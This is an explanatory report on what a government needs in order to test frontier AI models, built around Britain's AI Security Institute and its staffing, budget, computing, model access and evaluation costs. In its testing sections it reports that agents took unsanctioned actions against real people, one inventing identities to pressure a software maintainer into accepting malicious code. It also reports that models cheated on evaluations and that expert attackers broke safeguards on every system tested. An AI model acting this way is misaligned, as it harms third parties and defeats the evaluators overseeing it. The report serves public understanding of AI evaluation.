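# What a government needs to test frontier AI models: staff, money, computers, access and clearances

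## What a government does when it tests a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models test them before release, and since 2023 several governments have tested them too, to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether people could lose control of it. Such a test, called an evaluation, covers what a model can do, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the refusals and filters that developers add to prevent misuse. A model does not receive a licence for passing an evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first of these government testers, is not a regulator. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the institute does not aim to declare any system safe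 and that companies remain responsible for what they release.

AISI grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023. That November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where a number of countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), presented to Parliament the same month, made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute had to bring in nearly all its expertise from outside. AISI (2024) reported more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, up from a single AI researcher in the department eleven months before. In April 2024 the institute agreed with its American counterpart to test models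 jointly, and in November the two published a joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That month, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network).

### One model, from arrival to report

In April 2026 AISI published its results on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. This is a good case to follow because AISI gave the number of attempts, the limits on each and the reasons for caution.

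Before the model arrives, testers decide what question the test should answer. The Network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published a guide for testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its first step is to write down why the test is happening and exactly what it should measure. For Mythos Preview, the question was how far the model could get in attacking computer systems by itself. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI staff settle the methods and even draft the report before they receive a model, because a company close to a launch may leave them little time.

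The developer then has to give the testers access. In Britain this is voluntary. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic kept a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI until after its release. Testers also want more access than a paying customer gets. AISI asks for a version of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off the safeguards and train the model further, and regular talks with the company staff who know the model best.

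The tasks have to be ready by this point. AISI estimated that building its test suites had taken thousands of hours by November 2024. It tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges and a cyber range. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network. AISI's range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

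A model's first attempt is a poor guide to its best one, so the testers next try to get its best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. This is called elicitation. They may give the model a command line, have it produce several answers and keep the best, or use a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through a task. Two weeks of concentrated elicitation raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Testers risk tuning the set-up to the same tasks that will produce the score, so the Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the total, and holding back the remaining 20–30% until the final run.

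Testers start that run small to catch bugs, then use the full amount of computing. Mythos Preview got ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (a cap on how much text the model may read and write). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in three of the ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. It succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

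Containing the model during a run is a separate task, as AISI learned in July 2026. It was testing agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or browser. To see the most they could do, AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. General security monitoring caught the activity only afterwards, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. AISI is now adding one, and its teams must justify internet access case by case.

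Every test run produces a transcript, which records the model's instructions, messages and commands, and the responses it received. Staff check transcripts because a raw score can understate or overstate a model's ability. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at cyber tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. These attempts failed for reasons unrelated to skill. Cheating, by contrast, can inflate scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model checked for cheating sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut, such as searching the web for the solution or probing the test software for the answer. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, even though this slows its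 reports. The US Commerce Department's testing centre (originally the US AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026) has too many transcripts to review by hand. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how several AI models score each transcript for known kinds of cheating and the centre combines their scores.

A capture-the-flag task is simple to grade because the model either found the hidden string or did not. Written answers are harder, so specialists draw up a marking scheme, a second AI model applies it, and human experts mark a sample to check that its marks match theirs.

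The final step is to report the results. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it a way in. AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network, because the range had no active defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. These conclusions are fair, given that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts on an undefended target. AISI publishes only a selection of its results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them.

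The same range also shows how quickly a test becomes outdated. In July 2026 AISI and the US centre jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. By then four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten, whereas three months earlier a single success had been news. A government that wants to keep measuring the frontier has to keep building harder tasks, so the thousands of hours of work are an ongoing commitment.

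### Four kinds of test

How long testing takes depends on the kind of test. In 2024, AISI described a tiered system, which it called an ideal and still a work in progress. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of hand-tuned elicitation and some probing by experts. A very worrying result leads to several weeks of intensive work, which can include trials with human participants.

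Question sets are the quickest kind of test. AISI has one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. As a baseline for comparison, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. By late 2025 the best models were beating the experts by up to 60%. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, two AISI researchers, point out that multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but give a less complete picture. A question set needs specialists to write the questions and marking schemes, and more specialists to sit the test. It needs little computing, and ordinary customer access is often enough.

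An agent test, such as The Last Ones, gives the model tools and a goal and leaves it to work. These tests require more engineering. AISI lists a place to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to the developers' models, and the computing to host other models in-house. The computing bill is also far larger, since a single attempt can use 100 million tokens. Access matters more too. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers ran the American models with safeguards off, because they could learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refused to hack.

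Human trials measure whether people do better with the model than without it, which automated tests can only suggest. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with the help of frontier models and some with the internet alone. The odds of producing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This does not mean the probability was 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the same odds ratio would mean that about 54% of the model group did. Such a trial needs participants, scientists to design it and judge the results, sometimes a laboratory, and a lot of time. AISI considers it impractical to run one in every field, and uses human trials partly to learn what score on a cheaper test should cause concern.

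Testers usually work with a model's protections off, but to test the safeguards they leave them on and try to get past them. In two such tests that AISI ran six months apart on different models, the time an expert needed to find an attack that worked across a range of harmful biology requests rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. As of December 2025, AISI had found an attack of this sort on every system it had tested. The work needs skilled attackers and the same safeguards that the public will encounter. An unprotected model of similar ability also helps, because an attack counts as strong only if the answers it extracts are about as accurate as that model's.

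For all four kinds of testing, a government has to pay or bargain for the same inputs: staff, computing, access to the model, and access to secret knowledge, with secure rooms and systems to keep it in. AISI describes similar resources of its own: more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority use of public supercomputers, pre-release access to leading models, and an interim director who came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Testers who want to imitate a real attacker need sensitive information about who the attackers are and which routes to harm would work. The unreleased models are also commercial secrets, so AISI restricts information to named lists of staff and uses code names for the company and the test.

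### Why governments do not leave it to others

Secret knowledge was also central to Britain's case for founding the institute. Developers test their own models, and private evaluators test some of them too, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because these require very sensitive knowledge. It also argued that companies' tests followed no common standard, that outsiders could not verify the results, and that a government could not regulate a technology well without understanding it.

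The main objection is that private evaluators already have much of the skill, and AISI's history supports it. For the work AISI showed around the Bletchley summit, the security company Trail of Bits split a cyber-attack into separate tasks, and its experts judged how well models did on them. Another company, Faculty, worked on getting past safeguards. Three research organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, contributed the demonstrations on agents and on the difficulty of overseeing them. AISI has continued to rely on outsiders. One of the two main tests in the Kimi K3 report was a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and after the July 2026 incident AISI said it would work with METR on an independent review.

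It is plausible that only governments can run tests that draw on secret intelligence, though a state could vet a contractor's staff to run even those. Organisations outside government can also run tests that don't need secrets, such as a set of chemistry questions or a simulated office network. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of AISI's work is of each kind, because the tests that depend most on secrets are the least likely to be published.

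The department's point about understanding holds up better against the objection. In June 2023, with one AI researcher on its staff, it would have had to take any evaluator's or developer's findings largely on trust. Hiring private experts does not fix that unless someone inside government can tell good work from bad. This is a strong argument for employing a core group of experts, but a much weaker one for building every test in-house.

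## Britain's AI Security Institute: what £66 million a year pays for

In its job adverts, the AI Security Institute calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working to understand the risks of advanced AI. Besides its £66 million a year and at least 100 technical staff, it lists over £15 million in grants and priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion. These sums measure different things, so adding them up would give another government a badly wrong estimate of what its own institute would cost.

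### Money promised and money spent

The £66 million is a budget, and actual spending is hard to check. Until the summer of 2026, AISI was a unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a separate public body. DSIT's annual report and accounts for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026) show total spending of £15.5 billion. The breakdown by main area has lines for the Met Office and the UK Space Agency but none for AISI. The accounts also include AISI's staff in the figure for the core department, which averaged 3,831 full-time staff over the year.

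DSIT's research settlement includes £240 million for AISI over the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million AISI quotes. This may not be a cut, because AISI may draw on other budgets for some of its running costs. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. This would raise the average to £90 million a year if the Treasury spreads it over the same four years, or add £40 million a year if it spends the money over the last three. These figures are for announced funding rather than actual spending.

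AISI's spending for 2026–27 will be harder to follow, and readers may have to combine figures from two departments' accounts. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT and moved AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

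### Cost per head

AISI gives a figure for its technical staff but not for everyone else. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening Japan's own institute, Japan's Cabinet Office put the British institute's staff at a little over 200 in September 2025, including 90 specialists, and gave a target of 300. With 200 staff, £66 million comes to about £330,000 per employee, or £660,000 each if divided among only 100 technical staff.

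Both figures are the whole budget divided by the number of staff, so they include whatever AISI spends on contractors, outside research and the use of commercial models, as well as salaries. They probably exclude the cost of the supercomputers, which AISI lists separately from its £66 million.

If the AI Security Institute (AISI) still has about 200 staff, its annual pay bill must be roughly between £17 million and £47 million. DSIT's permanent staff cost about £84,000 each in 2025–26, including national insurance and pensions, so 200 people at that average would cost £17 million. AISI pays many of its specialists more than that. If all 200 earned £162,500, the top of the range in the institute's *Director AISI* advert, the bill would be about £47 million, including national insurance and an employer's pension contribution of about 29%. That leaves at least £19 million a year for other things,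 and probably more than £30 million, since few of the staff can be on a director's maximum.

Some of the rest goes on grants, but less than the headline figure of over £15 million suggests. That figure is for the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human values, which AISI and its Canadian counterpart launched in July 2025. It is not an annual cost, and some of the money may not be AISI's. Japan's Cabinet Office puts the fund at about ¥3 billion, or £15 million at the rate it uses, and describes it as a joint effort by public and private bodies in several countries. AISI's other schemes are smaller. In April 2025 it made 20 awards for research on society's resilience to AI, worth at most £4 million in total because AISI had capped bids at £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a £5 million programme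 for research on AI security with the same cap on bids.

Grants let AISI draw on university researchers who would never join the civil service, but AISI's staff have to choose the projects and follow them up. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, because it should not overstretch its technical staff, its most critical asset.

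Spending on contractors is the least visible part of AISI's budget. AISI has used outside companies since 2023, but DSIT reports consultancy spending as a single total for the core department and its agencies. That total was £104 million in 2025–26, double the year before, and AISI's share of it could be large or trivial.

### Hiring and pay

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which is slow. Top AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces the rule on open competition. In 2024 AISI asked the Commission for a faster way to hire.

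The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act already let the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justified it. DSIT argued that AISI had to start work quickly on an urgent goal and could not find the skills it needed elsewhere in government. For senior posts, however, a department normally has to get approval for each person, which would have delayed AISI's hiring. The Commission therefore tried out "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for agreed types of role without naming them first. Each candidate had to go through several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report every appointment. Once AISI had shown that it kept to these conditions, the Commission raised the limit. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

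The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 senior AISI hires, notified between April and October 2025. Seven are software or research engineers, or lead teams of them. Four are researchers or data scientists, including the head of alignment, which is the study of whether AI systems behave as their makers intend. The others are the head of testing, a chief information security officer, a technical programme manager and a technical engagement lead. All 15 have temporary 24-month posts. The total number of exemptions is higher, because the list leaves out less senior hires and people whose names the government keeps confidential.

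Engineers dominate the list because agent tests depend on a lot of purpose-built software. AISI also needs security experts, chemists, biologists and people with enough statistical training to judge what they can conclude from ten attempts at a task. None of the 15 has a job title in chemistry, biology or statistics. AISI may hire such people at lower pay, or bring them in through ordinary competitions, staff loans and contracts.

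All 15 are at Pay Band 2 or its equivalent, by salary, grade or both. In the civil service that is the level of a director, who runs a large part of a department. DSIT had only 35 senior civil servants in that band in March 2025. AISI advertised its own director's job at £100,000 to £162,500, so it seems willing to pay a good software engineer about as much as the person in charge. A government that ties pay to the number of people someone manages would struggle to do the same.

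Even so, AISI pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. The pension narrows the gap a little. DSIT paid about 29% of pensionable salary into the main civil service scheme, which is generous but won't mean much to a 30-year-old engineer on a two-year contract. AISI has instead widened its search. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire more of the people who work near the AI companies. It also says in its adverts that it may be able to take applicants of any nationality, though vetting limits what some recruits can then work on. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that recruits from around the world had "answered the call". Public service seems to be part of the attraction, since people with offers from AI companies could earn more there.

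It is harder to establish how long they stay. Excluding a broadband unit that joined during the year, 12.8% of DSIT's staff left the department in 2025–26, but AISI's rate could be very different. If nobody in the 24-month posts stayed on, AISI would have to replace about half of them every year. Its leadership has changed too. Adam Beaumont, the interim director from GCHQ, had joined only a few months before he wrote that review in December 2025. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

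Some staff who leave AISI will join the companies whose models they tested. Britain's Business Appointment Rules are meant to stop former officials and their new employers from exploiting inside knowledge. The rules apply for up to two years after senior civil servants leave, and up to one year after others do. DSIT received 33 applications under these rules in 2025–26 and approved all of them, 12 with conditions. So the rules can restrict what people do in a new job, but rarely stop them from taking it. That probably helps recruitment, since few engineers would join AISI if they couldn't work in the industry afterwards.

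### What the supercomputers are for

The £1.5 billion in computing is the value of national facilities to which AISI gets priority access, not the value of AISI's share. It covers the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers, and a programme to build an exascale machine, which could do a billion billion calculations a second. One large machine, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, and DSIT has committed £1 billion to expanding the Research Resource twentyfold. DSIT's AI group underspent its capital budget by £21.3 million in 2025–26 because building work on the supercomputer project fell behind.

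Most of the best-known models that AISI tests never run on these machines. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their closed models on computers they control, and testers send instructions and receive answers over the internet. For these tests, AISI needs ordinary servers to host the simulated networks and record the results. The heavy computing happens at the developer's end, and the cost is a charge for the text the model reads and writes.

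AISI needs its own AI chips for other work. Some of the models it has tested are openly available, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and AISI can run those itself. It can also retrain them, for example to remove their refusals and see what a malicious user could do with them. Beyond testing, AISI studies how reliably models behave as intended and how to keep control of one that does not. These experiments often involve training a model or examining its internal workings, which developers seldom allow on their best closed models.

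A government that only wants to test closed models therefore doesn't need a supercomputer. One that wants to test large open-weight models needs a modest number of AI chips, which it can rent. The main reason to seek priority access to a national supercomputer is research.

### Thirty models and what came of them

DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. techUK gives the same figure for the period from November 2023 to December 2025, which works out to about 15 models a year. Dividing £66 million by 15 gives £4.4 million per model, but that overstates the cost of a test because the same budget also pays for research, grants and advice to ministers.

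Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That count is hard to interpret, because one method that defeats every safeguard on a model matters more than twenty that each extract a single bad answer, and AISI does not publish enough for outsiders to tell which kind it found.

Showing that developers changed their models as a result is harder still. AISI says its work with companies lets it support their safety decisions, which could mean anything from prompting a delayed release to sending advice. The best public sign of its influence is that the time its experts needed to break models' biology safeguards rose from minutes to hours. Safeguards clearly improved, at least on the models AISI chose. But the companies also employ people to attack their own models and have commercial reasons to fix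 weaknesses, so AISI can claim only part of the credit.

Its influence inside government is easier to see. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told Burnham in late November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. On 30 November, Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for a G-20 agreement in 2027. He may have held that view already, but few governments could get such advice from their own staff, based on their own tests.

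The MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that AISI's testing before release had not prevented Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should give up its voluntary approach, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Her example is a fair criticism of the system but less so of AISI, which cannot order a company to change anything and would still lack that power with a bigger budget. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow. AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies that would be regulated, so the government may put its testers' access at risk if it threatens those companies with new rules.

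### Did money win AISI its access?

AISI lists early access to models among its resources, next to its funding. The funding came first, and it would be natural to conclude that it bought the access. Japan's Cabinet Office gives AISI's initial budget as £100 million, a sum no other government offered for this purpose in 2023.

The timing points to other causes too. According to the AI Security Institute's own timeline, within 11 weeks of starting work the team had signed up an advisory board of national security and machine learning experts, including Yoshua Bengio. By the end of October 2023 it had hired leaders from OpenAI, and by February 2024 it had added others from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford and had begun testing models before release. It still had only a few dozen researchers and could not have spent much of its money. The companies were therefore dealing with a handful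 of people they knew, backed by a prime minister who had just hosted their chief executives at Bletchley Park, rather than with a large, proven testing operation.

Ministers favour this explanation. A government spokesperson told the House of Lords that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The government has an interest in saying so, but the explanation makes sense. A company that lets in outsiders spends time and risks its secrets, and it gets more in return if they can find problems that its own staff missed.

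The evidence that links to the intelligence agencies helped AISI gain access is weaker. National security figures sat on the advisory board before the first tests, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer in March 2026 that the institute works with the national security community (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Companies may well value testers who know how real attackers operate. But Beaumont, the most prominent link to GCHQ, arrived more than a year after pre-release testing began, so his appointment cannot explain how AISI first got access to unreleased models.

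The US centre had about 30 staff and a budget of $10 million in 2024, by the Japanese count, but it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with AISI that December. A government therefore does not need to spend £66 million a year to get access to models, at least if the companies are based in its country. Japan is a closer comparison for other governments. Its institute had 31 people, some part-time, when it signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 on sharing information and developing tests. But Japan's Cabinet Office judged in April 2026 that the institute had not been able to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, and blamed a shortage of staff and money.

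Money probably matters less for getting access to models than for using that access well. AISI seems to have gained access because it started early and hired well-known people. The £100 million surely made those people easier to attract, though, and with only one case, no one can separate the effect of the money from that of the recruits. Money also doesn't guarantee continued access. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, and the institute lost its early access for 17 days even though its budget hadn't changed.

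## What one round of tests costs: AISI's experiments with larger token budgets

Developers charge testers by the token, a word or part of a word, so the computing cost of a test depends mostly on the token budget, which is the cap on tokens per attempt. In 2026 AISI published two studies of how models' scores change when testers raise this cap. The studies include enough figures to estimate the computing bill for a round of tests, and they show what testers miss when they spend too little.

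### Ten dollars a run

The first study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, came out in March. AISI and the security firm Irregular each tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI capped each run at 50 million tokens, and Irregular capped each at 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the response to it. No model can process 50 million tokens at once, so AISI gave the models a tool that compressed the record of their earlier work.

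Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. When the cap rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, the models solved another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. A run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged less than $1 on easy tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few.

Ten dollars buys so much text because an agent sends its history back to the model at every step, and developers charge far less for text the model has just processed. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of what AI agents can build on a fixed budget, counts this repeated input at a tenth of the cost of fresh input, and output at twice the cost of fresh input. At those rates, a 50-million-token run made up of 90% repeated input, 8% fresh input and 2% output would cost as much as 10.5 million tokens of fresh input.

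The second study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, followed in July and added software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The researchers tested 12 models on seven sets of tasks, though not every model took every set, with at least five attempts per task and caps of 5 to 100 million tokens. They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. On a pass-or-fail task, the score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded within that budget, so smaller budgets don't need separate runs.

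AISI reports the hacking results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes with a given probability. AISI estimates it by fitting a curve of success rate against human time, and uses a probability of 80%, while the better-known figures from METR use 50%. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

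The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours and listed only six tasks of eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the 14-hour figure is extrapolated beyond the longest task the models attempted. The rise from 2 to 14 hours still probably reflects a real difference in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty climbed steadily with length. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, this sevenfold rise reflects a larger increase in difficulty than a sevenfold rise among very short tasks would.

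### Why a small budget fails on the longest tasks first

AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. It took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the time a person would need for each with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve it. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

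A task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if k is 1, and five times as many if k is 0.7. A token cap that is ample for a ten-minute task can therefore stop a twenty-hour task halfway, and the tester records a failure even if the model was on course to succeed. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 20-hour simulated network, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

The fit is loose, though. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's hacking suite on every attempt with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. A cap matters most for tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and these six were well within Mythos Preview's abilities.

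AISI also estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. These numbers grow much faster than the power law predicts. Even with k at its highest value of 1, if a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, a one-hour task would take 300,000. Starting from The Last Ones, at 20 hours and 30 million tokens, the law predicts only 50 to 60 million for a 40-hour week. AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it gave these figures. The two may differ because the exponent describes the successes that used the fewest tokens and the rule of thumb describes more typical runs.

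A government planning its budget should lean towards the larger numbers, because a cap has to leave room for slow successes as well as the fastest one, and a failed run may use up the whole cap. In one real example at that scale, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on a program that would have taken a human engineer weeks. The example comes from MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

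### Working out the bill

The computing cost of a round of tests is a simple product:

cost = models × tasks × repeats × cost per run

Testing one model on the 78 hacking tasks from the July study, with ten repeats of each, takes 780 runs. That would cost $7,800 at $10 a run, or $46,800 at $60 a run. The higher figure is a ceiling for models at those prices, because it assumes that every run costs more than the most expensive one AISI saw in March. At AISI's pace of about 15 models a year, the annual cost would be between $117,000 and $702,000, or at most about 1% of its £66 million budget.

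Ten attempts at a single task give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Running fewer attempts would save money but make the estimate even less precise.

For longer runs, the formula requires a price per token. AISI's average run cost $10 and used no more than 50 million tokens, so the average price was at least $0.20 per million tokens. Runs that used all 50 million cost less than $60, or less than $1.20 per million. The table applies this price range to longer tasks.

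| Test of one model | Runs | Tokens per run | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 10 attempts | 10 | 100 million | $200–$1,200 |
| 10 week-long tasks, 10 repeats | 100 | 1 billion | $20,000–$120,000 |
| 78 week-long tasks, 10 repeats | 780 | 1 billion | $156,000–$936,000 |
| 78 week-long tasks, 10 repeats | 780 | 5 billion | $780,000–$4.7 million |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that every run uses its full budget and that prices stay at March 2026 levels for models from late 2025. A newer model may cost more per token or need fewer tokens. The table also includes costs for tests that hardly exist yet, since nobody has published a suite of 78 week-long hacking tasks. Even a small institute could afford the computing for the tests that AISI was running in early 2026, but it couldn't afford to give every model a full set of week-long tasks.

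### Tasks, experts and laboratories

The formula leaves out most of the work that people do. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each transcript from the 780 runs, checking for cheating and technical faults, the job would take 195 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work.

Writing the tasks also costs money. AISI doesn't say what it spent on building The Last Ones, but METR (2026) estimates the cost of two well-known sets of biology questions at about $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A tester can use a question set on many models, but METR points out that models tend to beat most such tests within months, which makes the yearly cost higher than it looks. Upkeep is cheaper. The group that maintains Inspect Evals, a free library of tests used by AISI and the US centre, asked for $50,000 on the funding site Manifund to keep going while it looked for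 longer-term money.

Measuring a time horizon also requires knowing how long people take, and the best way to find out is to pay experts to do the tasks. METR pays $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Its experts need a degree from a leading university or more than three years' relevant experience, and must pass a qualifying task. At those rates, timing three experts on a 20-hour task would cost $4,500 to $15,000. A 40-hour task would cost $9,000 to $30,000, and 78 such tasks would cost $700,000 to $2.3 million. A tester pays this once per task, not once per model, but has to pay again whenever the tasks become too easy for the models.

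Testers therefore do less human timing on long tasks, which matter most for new models. AISI had timed people on just over a third of its hacking tasks by May 2026 and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Checking a figure like that against real people takes several days of each expert's time.

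Even measured times can mislead. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that people could drop tasks when they got stuck, that most had to stop at eight hours, and that METR averaged only the successful attempts. These practices, along with METR's bonuses for speed, make long tasks look shorter than they are. On the other hand, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its times as those of a new hire or freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

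Human trials in biology cost even more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial, run by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters off, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

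Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of the group without it, and the difference was not significant. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, though. The organisers had expected about 40% to succeed with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard sample-size formula, an 80% chance would take roughly 630 participants, four times as many as the trial had. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence for or against a moderate one.

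The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. The total cost was 40 times the upper estimate for putting one model through the hacking tasks. METR still argues that the scarce resource is people who can organise such a trial, and proposes running one about every six months, which would cost $3.8 million a year at the same price. Trials also go out of date quickly, since four new frontier models came out while this one was running.

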